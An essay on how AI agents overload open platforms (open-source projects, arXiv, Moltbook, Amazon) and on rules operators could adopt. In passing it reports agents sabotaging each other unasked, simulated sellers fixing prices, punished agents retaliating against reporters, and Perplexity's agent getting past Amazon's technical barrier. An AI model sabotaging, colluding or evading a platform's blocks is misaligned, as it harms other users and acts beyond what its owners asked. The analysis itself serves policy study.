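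Lamb thought most of the new requests came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human checking. Such requests take far less effort to create than to review. Lamb had previously tried to give every contributor a careful review, because anyone who had learned the program well enough to change it had shown some commitment. *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world* (Wiles, 2026) describes the effort a request once required as a natural gate.

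Even a small surplus of requests creates a growing backlog. Suppose maintainers can review 100 requests a week and receive 90. If AI raises the number they receive to 110, the queue grows by 200 in 20 weeks, although nobody has broken a rule. MUD builders had the same problem when a few players automated their hunting and the monsters ran out. Builders could add more monsters, but a project cannot easily add people who know its code.

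Reviewers can also waste time on the conversation that follows. In an earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb complained that review comments got what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes. Lamb could have questioned a model directly instead of going through the contributor.

Other projects report similar problems. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examines pull requests that maintainers had labelled as worthless AI output. Projects rarely accepted these pull requests and typically closed them within three days. Their number began to climb in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026.

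The drop after May could mean that contributions improved, or that tired maintainers stopped labelling them. DataFusion's queue grew fastest in the autumn, which makes a general improvement less likely. The labels are also uncertain. Contributors admitted using AI in only 14% of cases, and some maintainers' only stated reason was that a request looked like AI, so they may have rejected some human work.

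Wikipedia's editors face the same imbalance, because anyone can generate an article in a minute and somebody then has to check its sources. In August 2025, the English Wikipedia began letting administrators skip the usual week of discussion before deleting pages that were plainly unreviewed AI output. The rule applies whether a person pasted in the text or an agent posted it by itself, and an editor checking the page may not be able to tell which happened.

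On arXiv, the scarce resource is volunteer moderators' time. The archive received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors sent many poor papers and took up far too much of the moderators' time (quoted in Gault, 2026). Good papers could wait for weeks as a result.

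Some of these authors broke the rules. arXiv allows AI as a research tool if authors disclose it, but it said many new submissions fell short of its standards. The prediction still holds because moderators have to spend time on every paper, acceptable or not, before they can judge it.

### A cap, and then a record

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris called the cap a stopgap. arXiv had already tried several times to restrict who could submit and what they could submit. According to Gault, these attempts included a ban on most review articles and position papers in computer science, one-year bans for people who submit AI slop, and a rule from January that newcomers need an endorsement from an established author. Before January, an academic email address had been enough.

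arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, although October is a day longer. Submissions had grown by about 3% a month on average over the previous two years.

If a few people sending many papers each had caused the growth, the cap of two papers per person should have reduced the total. For example, if 1,000 people sent five papers each and 35,000 sent one, the cap would remove 3,000 papers, reducing the total from 40,000 to 37,000. The total increased instead, which suggests that many people were each sending one or two papers, as the cap allows.

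Busy authors may also have got round the limit. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it counts only the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns. A group of ten could still send 20 papers a month. One month of data isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show whether the cap improved the papers or gave moderators a fairer workload, which was one of its aims.

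On DataFusion, the monthly number of accounts opening their first pull request more than tripled between June and October. Some of these accounts probably belonged to people running agents across many projects, but Wiles thought most contributors meant well and were overwhelming maintainers by accident.

Some AI-assisted contributions to software projects are now useful. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a component for displaying text terminals, and estimated in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that 80% of the project's pull requests involve AI. Users used to report a bug and wait until de Icaza had a free evening, but many now send a fix. About a year earlier, such fixes were wrong or hid the problem, but lately most have been roughly right. AI clearly gives these users something they want, though SwiftTerm is one small project, and de Icaza also described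 contributors who paste a maintainer's objections into a chatbot and send back whatever it writes.

Ordinary players kept gold farms in business by buying gold, whereas ordinary users of arXiv and open-source projects run the AI themselves. There may be no farm to ban or seller to sue, and the people responsible are often the platform's intended users.

### How much of Moltbook people directed

People were behind much of Moltbook's activity too. Security researchers at Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. Anyone could post as an agent by sending the site a simple web request. Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

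Wiz's findings show who could control the accounts, but not who wrote each post. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out from the timing of posts. An agent left alone wakes on a timer, so it should post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts it whenever they feel like it. For each account, Li calculated

variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap.

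Li scored each account by how much the gaps between its posts varied relative to the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. Li also looked for the first posts behind six widely spread stories, including a crustacean religion and manifestos against humanity, and none came from a clearly autonomous account.

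These percentages depend on a rough measure. A person's script can post exactly every ten minutes, and an agent may post irregularly because it skips a turn when it finds nothing to answer. The content of posts and the profiles of owners, two other possible signs of human influence, did not match the timing. Li relied instead on a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, and Li took this to mean that people had returned first. But regular accounts were common over the next few days, and Li suggested this was because agents on timers had come back before people did.

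Even an agent that posts on a timer follows its owner's wishes to some extent. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that owners write files describing an agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits. It compares the resulting agents to directed personas, but notes that once running, they also respond to each other in ways that no single owner controls. People probably started most of what made Moltbook famous, though the exact share of autonomous activity remains unknown.

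### Votes that nobody used

Moltbook had the conditions in which votes failed in *Team Fortress 2*. If each agent had one vote, the average owner had 88, and Wiz found that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop. Moltbook's votes also failed to separate good posts from bad. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments had no upvotes, and only 1,084 of 6.7 million had a downvote.

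But the votes failed because agents rarely cast them. Moltbook's instructions encouraged agents to upvote good posts, and the agents ignored this until the site made voting a step in the checklist. These studies of Moltbook don't report agents voting as a block, as the *Team Fortress 2* bots did, or making false complaints, so the prediction remains untested outside games.

People with many accounts found easier ways to get attention. Four accounts posted almost a third of all comments in the first part of Li's study, nearly all of them on 5 February. They usually commented on posts that were only minutes old, where other agents were likely to see the comments. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li thought one person ran all four, although their comments were more varied than this would suggest. 10a Labs recorded about 5,000 posts in one minute,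 despite a puzzle meant to keep scripts out.

Better voting might not have changed the agents' behaviour anyway. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found that agents hardly adjusted what they wrote in response to feedback or to the agents they talked with. The researchers assumed that every account was an agent, so owners may be responsible for some of this lack of adjustment.

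On arXiv and in most open-source projects, a moderator or maintainer decides what to accept, so a person with 100 accounts can waste these reviewers' time but cannot outvote them. Making accounts harder to get does not settle whom the reviewers should trust. Chiang cited the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, two attacks on widely used software in which the malicious versions came from accounts their projects already trusted.

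### Does policing follow revenue?

Cases that fit this prediction are easy to find. arXiv doesn't charge for submissions, so each extra paper adds work but no income, and it set a cap on submissions. Moltbook was famous for how many agents it had, and at first it didn't limit registrations. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) records that Meta bought the company on 10 March 2026.

Other cases fit the prediction less well. Moltbook introduced posting limits and content filters in the weeks before the sale, although these reduced the activity it could advertise. In 2026 GitHub, which hosts DataFusion, began letting maintainers restrict pull requests to people they had already added to a project. GitHub sells an AI coding assistant, so it might have been expected to welcome more AI-written code.

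Financial interest could also explain strict enforcement, since GitHub needs maintainers to stay and a forum full of spam is worth less to a buyer. But if strict and lax enforcement both count as evidence for the prediction, nothing could disprove it. A real test would compare how often one operator removed abusive agents before and after its income changed, for example when a shop started to earn a commission on agents' purchases. Nobody has published internal records for arXiv, GitHub or Moltbook like those that exposed Papaya's bots.

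### The case against the comparison

Games may be a poor guide to agents elsewhere because few other places share their reason for forbidding automation. Players value a rare mount for the effort it took to earn, but a shop makes the same sale whether a person or an agent orders the shoes, and it would lose money by banning the agent. A software maintainer who wants a bug fixed likewise has no reason to prefer three evenings of human work to ten minutes of a model's.

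Some software projects already work this way. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes two, Flue and tldraw, that refuse pull requests from outsiders but use their own agents to write code. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit with almost 800 pull requests waiting by late June, set up teams of agents to sort, reproduce and fix reported problems, with a person approving the result. The maintainers of all three projects object to unsolicited work from strangers' agents but are happy to use agents they control.

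Many agents also act for someone the platform can identify. Consumer agents such as OpenAI's Dots act through accounts that their users connect. When one of them shops, the seller has a name, a card and a delivery address. A farmer's bot was one of hundreds of disposable accounts, and the farmer's name was usually unknown. A customer who values an account with ten years of orders has far more to lose from a ban than a farmer who can replace a bot for 50 cents.

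Finally, game bots followed their scripts. Lee, Bu and colleagues make a similar point about automated trading programs, which they see as a society of trading firms rather than of programs because the firms chose every strategy in advance. By this reasoning, the history of game bots is mostly a history of the farmers, griefers and bored players who used them. But Anthropic's turf-war agents sabotaged each other although nobody had told them to. Bans and prices worked on game bots by changing what their owners wanted to do, and an owner who never asked for sabotage has no such intention to change.

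Some of the predictions hold despite these differences. Agents can cause a shortage even at a shop that welcomes them. Suppose the shop has 100 concert tickets, and 500 agents check its page every second. People without agents will get nothing, even if each agent is buying one ticket for a real customer who pays with their own card. The shop has sold every ticket and may see no problem, just as a player who bought cheap ore had little reason to complain about the bots that mined it.

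Effort also mattered where it wasn't the goal. DataFusion's maintainers wanted good code, but the work of writing a request had limited how many they received and shown which contributors were serious. Both benefits disappeared when requests no longer took that work to write. Boboris likewise wrote that before AI there had been a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce papers.

Knowing the owner helps less if one owner can have many agents. Moltbook asked owners to confirm each agent by email and with a post on X, and still had 88 agents per owner. A company such as OpenAI may also know which customer is running an agent when the operators of the forum it visits do not. The argument is strongest for shops, where every order needs a payment, and weakest for places that are free to use.

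The objection about unrequested actions is the hardest to answer. Moltbook offers some reassurance, because its agents followed their instructions closely. Limits on posting changed their behaviour at once, and when the site redesigned its checklist in March, the number of daily posts halved. But those agents had a short list of simple tasks. An agent with a difficult goal and hours to pursue it has many more chances to do something its owner did not foresee, and no game operator has dealt with large numbers of such agents.

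### Bots that help a group

Accounts of bots in games also overrepresent harm, because operators and players rarely write about bots that cause no trouble. But experiments show that a few bots can make a group of people work better.

Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis reported the best-known example in *Nature* in 2017. They placed 4,000 people in 230 online networks of 20 positions each. Every player had to pick a colour different from their direct neighbours' colours, and could see only those neighbours. In some networks, bots held three of the positions. The bots normally chose the colour that caused the fewest clashes, but some chose at random a certain share of the time. Bots that chose at random 10% of the time and held central positions cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%.

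Mistakes can help a group that is stuck. Suppose four people in a row each need a different color from their neighbors, and they have chosen red, blue, blue and red. The two in the middle clash, but if either switches to red, they clash with the person on their other side. The people at the ends have no clash, so they have no reason to change. If the first person changes to blue anyway, the second has blue on both sides and switches to red. The row becomes blue, red, blue, red, with no clashes. People are reluctant to make moves that look wrong, so a bot can help by making them.

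Bots have also helped outside the laboratory. ClueBot NG, which removes vandalism from the English Wikipedia, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker found that editors took almost twice as long to undo bad edits during these outages as they did at normal times. Editors did eventually catch up, so the bot mainly saved time, which arXiv's moderators and DataFusion's maintainers lack.

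Other kinds of help can weaken cooperation. In a 2023 experiment by Shirado and colleagues, 150 pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles in a game where they did better by giving way to each other. Automatic braking made people more considerate, but automatic steering stopped them from learning to take turns because each driver could leave the problem to the machine.

Language-model agents might not help a group as the colour-matching bots did. Those bots helped because they were slightly unpredictable, whereas copies of one model often make the same choice. A designer could add randomness, but Shirado and Christakis also chose how many bots to use and where to put them, and gave them the same goal as the people. On an open platform, thousands of owners make those decisions separately, and a network with three helpful bots may soon have 300 with different goals.

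## Rules that platforms could adopt for agents

The operator of an open platform has to set rules for agents that other people bring. Some of those people want to profit from abuse, and some want to cause disruption. Most are honest, but their agents can still overload the platform together. Judging by what happened in games, the main options would probably deal with these problems as follows.

| Rule | Abuse for profit | Overload by honest users | Deliberate disruption | Main cost |
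|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on agents | Weak if agents pass as people | Strong if agents identify themselves | Weak | Users lose a tool |
| Registration and labels | Weak alone | Some help | Weak | Reviewers' time |
| One account per person | Strong | Weak | Strong against rigged votes | Privacy |
| Forfeitable deposit | Strong if detection is quick | Weak | Weak | Innocent people lose money |
| Limit per owner | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Heavy users are held back |
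| Separate channel for agents | Weak | Strong | Weak | Two systems to maintain |
| Redesigned task | Strong | Strong | Weak | Everyone has to adapt |

### Amazon's attempt to keep agents out

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to keep unapproved agents out of its store. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent, the Assistant, that can search for products and buy them through the user's own Amazon account. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon told Perplexity that agents had to act openly in its store and that Comet was not allowed there at all. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.

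Amazon sued that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and under a similar California law. The federal law covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. To sue, the owner must also have lost at least $5,000 in a year.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon and destroy the data they had collected there. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Chesney relied on an earlier case that Facebook had won against Power Ventures, which had kept using Facebook on its customers' behalf after Facebook told it to stop. On this reasoning, a customer's permission was not enough to let Perplexity's agents use Amazon if Amazon refused.

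The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order about a week later and cancelled it on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) shows how much depended on the way the Assistant works:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer.
2. It sends them to Perplexity's servers.
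3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser carries them out, and only the browser contacts Amazon.

The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person". Power Ventures, by contrast, had used its own systems to send messages through Facebook. McCarthy (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could expose customers to criminal charges for using an agent.

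Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerned only a temporary order and the two hacking laws, and the result might differ for an agent whose maker's servers contact the shop directly. The court also said that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service.

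Amazon relied on those terms on 20 September, when it began blocking Meta's agent, Muse, and told customers that an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had agreed to. The next day it filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If a trial shows that those servers did contact Amazon's, the August reasoning may no longer apply.

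### Why Glider's maker lost and Perplexity did not

The Ninth Circuit also decided the Glider case, *MDY v. Blizzard*, in 2010. Glider and Comet both ran on the customer's computer and used the customer's account. Glider's maker had got around a barrier, and so had Comet's, if Amazon's account is right. In each case the court refused to treat breaking a website's or game's rules as a more serious offence, whether copyright infringement or hacking.

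Glider's maker still lost, because Blizzard could use a law against selling tools that get around certain barriers. A seller can break that law no matter who uses the tool, whereas the hacking law applies to the person who enters the computer, and the court decided that this was the customer. The law on barriers protects access to copyrighted works, which included a live game world but may not include a page for ordering goods, so Amazon might have trouble using Blizzard's argument.

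### The right to refuse and the choice of tool

Amazon says a business should be free to decide whether to deal with an agent. Its spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also objected that Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details and bypassed the personalised parts of its pages. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could not see passwords or payment methods.

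Perplexity says that customers may choose their own assistant. It compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than display a page. The court did not settle which comparison was better, but it wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

The restaurant comparison fits a company that takes orders from many people under its own name better than it fits a browser. Amazon also has a financial interest, since it offers its own shopping assistants, Rufus and Buy For Me. Perplexity wrote in a blog post quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads". Perplexity has an equally obvious interest in keeping its customers.

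Blizzard could argue that banning bots from *World of Warcraft* protected other players, because bots took monsters those players wanted to kill. A Comet user who buys a kettle on Amazon takes nothing from other customers unless kettles are scarce, so Amazon has a weaker case for banning agents from everyday shopping than it would have for concert tickets. Its case is stronger if an agent handles passwords carelessly, because a stolen account can harm people who never chose to use an agent.

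Bans did not get rid of bots in games, even though game operators had more power than a shop does. Blizzard could search a player's computer with Warden, while Amazon sees only what a browser sends it. The detectors in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* mistook more than a third of agents for people. A ban might therefore mostly catch agents that identify themselves as agents. It would also take a useful tool from people who find the website hard to use, such as those with poor eyesight.

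### Registration, labels and signatures

Wikipedia allows useful bots and asks their owners to register them. On the English Wikipedia, the owner describes the task and how often the bot will edit. A volunteer from the Bot Approvals Group may then allow a short trial, often limited to a few dozen edits, and anyone can look at the results. An approved bot gets a marker on its account that lets editors hide its routine edits from their lists of recent changes. The owner remains responsible for what the bot does and needs new approval for a different kind of task. The bot may be blocked if it malfunctions.

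A trial works well for a bot that corrects the same formatting error 50,000 times, because 50 edits show most of what it will do. It reveals less about a language-model agent, which may later face a situation that didn't arise during the trial. Platforms could instead limit what an approved agent can do, for example by letting it suggest changes but not make them. Volunteers would also need time to review applications. At two hours each, 1,000 applications would take 2,000 hours.

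*Not all who are bots are evil* (Makhortykh, Urman and colleagues, 2022) compared nine platforms and found that few had clear rules for identifying bots. Wikipedia and Telegram required the word "bot" in the account's name, Viber had bots register on a separate site, and Discord gave them their own rate limits. The other five had no compulsory way to tell bots from people. The comparison relied mostly on official documents from 2020 and 2021, so it could not show how well the rules worked.

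A digital signature is much harder to fake than a name. The company that runs an agent keeps a secret key and uses it to sign each request the agent sends to a website. The website checks the signature against a public key the company has published. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way in 2025. A valid signature shows which company sent the agent, but it doesn't identify the user or show that the agent will behave. An unsigned agent may look like a person's browser.

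*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed an identifier for each running copy of an agent. The identifier could link to certificates showing, for example, which tools the agent may use or how closely someone supervises it. If an agent splits a job among several helpers, the identifier could connect their actions to the original agent. A website could then block one harmful agent without blocking everyone who uses the same model.

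Chan and colleagues support this mainly with comparisons, such as car licence plates and the certificates that secure websites. They also describe a discouraging precedent in TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a certificate that was easy to get, and one study found that sites with it were less trustworthy than those without.

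Labels also have little effect if nobody acts on them. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues signed every action in their simulated town but enforced no rules, there was as much crime as without signatures. Developers also have no reason to label an agent if the label only makes it easier to ban. Amazon, for example, asked Perplexity to be open about its agent but did not intend to admit the agent. A platform that wants honest labels has to offer labelled agents something, such as faster access or pages that are easier to read.

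### Proving that an account belongs to a person

On Moltbook, each owner had 88 agents on average, so knowing that an account is an agent does not show how many others its owner controls. "Personhood credentials", which Steven Adler and colleagues proposed in 2024, could address this. A trusted body, perhaps a government office, would issue a credential to someone after checking that they were a real person and did not already have one. The holder could prove to a website that they had a credential without revealing their name. The website could recognise an attempt to open a second account, but two websites could not compare records to find out that they had the same user.

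Friedman and Resnick suggested a similar identifier in 2001, which each person could get only once in each community. It would solve the problem in their model because a cheat could not return as a newcomer. It would also have made it hard for one person to fill a *Team Fortress 2* team with seven bots.

A credential shows that a person is behind an account, but that person may have let an agent run it. The credential is still enough for many purposes. For example, a forum could use it to limit each person to one agent. People could also rent out their credentials. If a farmer can rent them for $5 each, each account costs only $5 more, but the farmer needs 1,000 willing people for 1,000 accounts and has to find new people after a ban. Farmers could also use stolen identities, as in *Lineage Classic*.

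The main risk is to privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to people could expose those people if records leak, and could discourage whistleblowers and people with unpopular ideas. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them only for a good reason, such as a court case. The critic of the *Team Fortress 2* bots who had police at his door shows what can happen when abusers learn someone's identity. Credentials that hide the holder's name avoid much of this danger, but whoever issues them still has to check who people are, and some people have no documents to show.

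A mistaken ban is also much worse when nobody can open a second account. A wrongly banned *Old School RuneScape* player can start again with a new character, but someone whose only credential for a large shop or forum is banned may never get back in. The operator would therefore need a good appeals process and bans that eventually expire.

### A $40 deposit

An operator can also make abuse unprofitable without learning who anyone is. Suppose an abusive account costs $10 to set up, earns $1 a day and lasts 50 days before the operator closes it. By the formula for deterring farmers, its owner makes $50 − $10 = $40. If the operator requires a deposit of $40 and keeps it when it bans the account, the owner's profit is

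$50 − $10 − $40 = $0.

The right deposit depends on how quickly the operator finds abuse. If it takes 100 days, the owner still makes $50 after losing the deposit. If it takes 20 days, a deposit of $10 is enough. The operator also has to hold the money for a while after an account closes, because owners who expect a ban wave could otherwise withdraw their deposits the day before.

A $40 fee would deter the abuser as well as a $40 deposit, but it would also take $40 from every honest user. Honest users get a deposit back when they leave, though some cannot afford to put it down. The better-paid gold farmers in the 2011 survey earned $1.50 an hour, so $40 would be about 27 hours' pay for them.

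An honest user who is wrongly banned loses the $40 deposit and the $10 the account cost. The abuser loses the same $50 but has already earned $50, and so breaks even. The honest user may also lose years of messages, reviews or sales records, which a disposable account never had.

In the earlier example of a game with a million accounts, the test wrongly flagged 38,000 people. If the operator banned them all, it would take $1.52 million in deposits from innocent users. The operator should therefore have a person review each case before it keeps any money, and allow appeals. Giving forfeited deposits to a charity would also be sensible, because an operator that keeps them earns more when it wrongly bans more people.

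Deposits do much less to stop people who want to disrupt a platform. They don't need to make a profit, so a deposit only makes disruption more expensive. The seven accounts that could control a *Team Fortress 2* team would cost $350, including deposits. If they lasted 50 days, that would be $7 a day, which someone with a job could easily afford. Spying on 2b2t took only a few accounts, so it would have been cheaper still. Faster detection would help more than a larger deposit. If the operator closed the seven accounts within a day, the same disruption would cost $350 a day.

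### Limits, separate channels and different tasks

Honest users can overload a platform without breaking any rule. Platforms can address this by limiting each owner's activity, as arXiv does with its cap on submissions. The limit has to apply to owners rather than accounts, because a forum that allows ten posts per account per day would allow 880 from someone with 88 agents. It also restricts people with a good reason to do a lot, such as a researcher who finishes three papers in the same month.

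A speed limit like SpaceMolt's removes the advantage of fast programs. An online shop could limit how often anyone can refresh a page, and most human customers would never notice.

Chan and colleagues also proposed separate channels for agents, like the guest network on a home router. If a malicious message began to spread from agent to agent, the operator could close their channel while people carried on using the site. The operator could also collect better data on what agents do. To attract agents, the channel could have simpler pages and higher limits. Chan and colleagues argued in January 2025 for building these channels soon, before agents learned to use websites made for people. Comet and Muse can already use such websites, so a channel now has to be clearly better than the ordinary site to attract them.

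Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a more ambitious version in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They call markets where agents trade with each other a "sandbox economy" and ask how easily trouble there could spread to the human economy. A separate currency for agents could slow that spread. They base the warning partly on the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. They argue by analogy and have not tested such a currency.

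For decades, operators of online games have created currencies meant to stay inside the game, and gold farmers have sold them for dollars anyway. Jagex's limits on trade in *RuneScape* reduced these sales but also got in the way of ordinary players. An agent currency would probably be sold for real money too if people outside the platform wanted what it could buy. An official exchange, like the ones some games run, at least lets the operator monitor the trades that go through it and shut it down in an emergency.

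A separate market for agents would still be unfair, because people who could pay for the best agent would have an advantage in every purchase. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Limits on how fast agents can act would not remove this advantage.

Sometimes the operator can change the task so that automation gives no advantage. For example, the shop with 100 concert tickets and hundreds of agents watching its page could accept requests for a whole day and then draw names at random. An agent that asks in the first second would then have the same chance as a person who asks that evening. The shop would still have to stop people from entering repeatedly. If 999 people enter once and another enters through 88 accounts, that person can expect about eight tickets, while each of the others has a 9% chance of one.

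As with LegendMUD's deathtraps, redesign lets platforms avoid accusing anyone, and it also works against undetected agents. But it changes the experience for everybody. Keen fans can no longer improve their chances of a ticket by getting up early, and someone who needs one today has to wait. Software projects that ask outsiders for bug reports instead of code lose some good contributors along with the careless ones.

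### Who answers for an agent

Enforcing any of these rules eventually means penalizing someone. The Ninth Circuit decided that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers, which protected Perplexity but left its customers in a less certain position. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now bring claims against those customers. Someone who tells an agent to find a cheap flight could easily break a site's terms without ever having read them.

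Goldman also recalled a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets. As Goldman understood it, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG helped them avoid being blocked. Courts may therefore hold a software company responsible if it gives its users enough help, but nobody yet knows how much is enough.

It seems fair to hold users responsible for what they ask an agent to do. Someone who tells an agent to buy 200 tickets for resale should not be able to blame the software. But nobody asked for the sabotage in Anthropic's turf-war experiment. A user could not have prevented it, but the company that trained the model might have. Punishing the agent's account would not help much. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town, punished agents went back to crime and often took revenge on whoever had reported them.

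The law has rules for people who act on someone else's behalf, such as employees and estate agents. The position paper *AI agent agency* argues that these rules have serious limitations when applied to programs. A person who exceeds instructions can be sued for damages, which a program could not pay. Chan and colleagues point out that several parties may share responsibility, such as an employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both.

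These rules help a victim only if the victim can find out whose agent it was. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tested a way to do this without registering every agent in advance. An investigator puts a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it, and the company that provides the model searches its records for that text. The method identified agents almost perfectly when their owners were not trying to hide. When owners were trying to hide, the investigator could build the signal into the meaning of the text so that it survived rewording, and filtering it out made the agent worse at its task.

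This method has some of the best evidence of any proposal for making owners accountable, because the researchers tested it on real agents. But it depends on the model company keeping records and agreeing to search them, so someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer could avoid it. The company would also need to refuse improper requests, or a platform could use the method to unmask its critics.

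### Who decides

The platform's operator usually makes the rules, because it owns the servers and bears the consequences of mistakes. Its interests also differ from its users', as Amazon's do when customers' agents skip its advertisements. Courts and legislatures can limit the operator, but they move slowly and cannot set a posting limit for every forum. Users know best which kinds of automation bother them.

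Amazon's message to Muse users relied on their having agreed to the company's conditions. Clicking "I agree" is weak evidence that someone wants a rule, especially if they need the account. LambdaMOO's residents had a more useful form of consent, since they could opt out of Cobot's statistics and still use the Living Room. A forum could let people hide posts from agents or refuse messages from them. These controls would help with annoying agents but wouldn't prevent shortages, since hiding every agent on a ticket site doesn't stop them from buying all the tickets.

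Users have to decide together on rules for shared resources. Players cast more than a million votes when Jagex polled them on free trade in *RuneScape*, and Wikipedia's editors discuss their bot rules in public. On a site like Moltbook, a vote open to every account would be easy to rig. The site's operator could count only accounts that existed before it announced the vote, or those with a long record of normal use. Newcomers would then have less say, and affected people without accounts, such as readers of an archive full of poor papers, would have none.

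A large forum could also allow agents in some sections and keep others for people, as an MMO can run servers with different rules. People who disagree about agents could then each have what they want, as long as the sections don't share scarce moderators. Amazon can't do this as easily, because all its customers buy from the same stock.

### When every agent obeys the rules

Rules for individual accounts may miss problems that arise in groups of agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, describes three ways such groups can go wrong. Agents may want the same result but fail to coordinate, they may come into conflict, or they may cooperate against everyone else's interests. Anthropic's simulated sellers did the last of these when they matched each other's prices to the penny. Each seller could have been a registered agent with a known owner,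 a full deposit and a modest number of requests.

Their report draws on experiments and past incidents, which provide evidence that such failures can happen. Estimates of how often they will happen among more capable agents still rest largely on argument. A shop or marketplace could look for these failures in its own records, for example by checking whether prices rise when more sellers hand their pricing to agents.

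Hyland-Wood and colleagues came closest to testing the kind of shared infrastructure that Chan and colleagues want. The strictest rule they tested blocked 341 attempted crimes in 18 runs, which was possible because a program could recognise a punch or a theft from the command. A rule against agreeing on prices is much harder to write, because agents can reach an agreement through ordinary price changes, each of which is allowed.

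Platforms could get better evidence by introducing a rule in some places before others. A company that hosts thousands of similar forums could choose half of them at random, require a deposit there for three months, and compare the amount of abuse and the numbers of new members and successful appeals between the two halves. The last two figures would show how much the rule harmed honest people. Game operators have rarely published such data.
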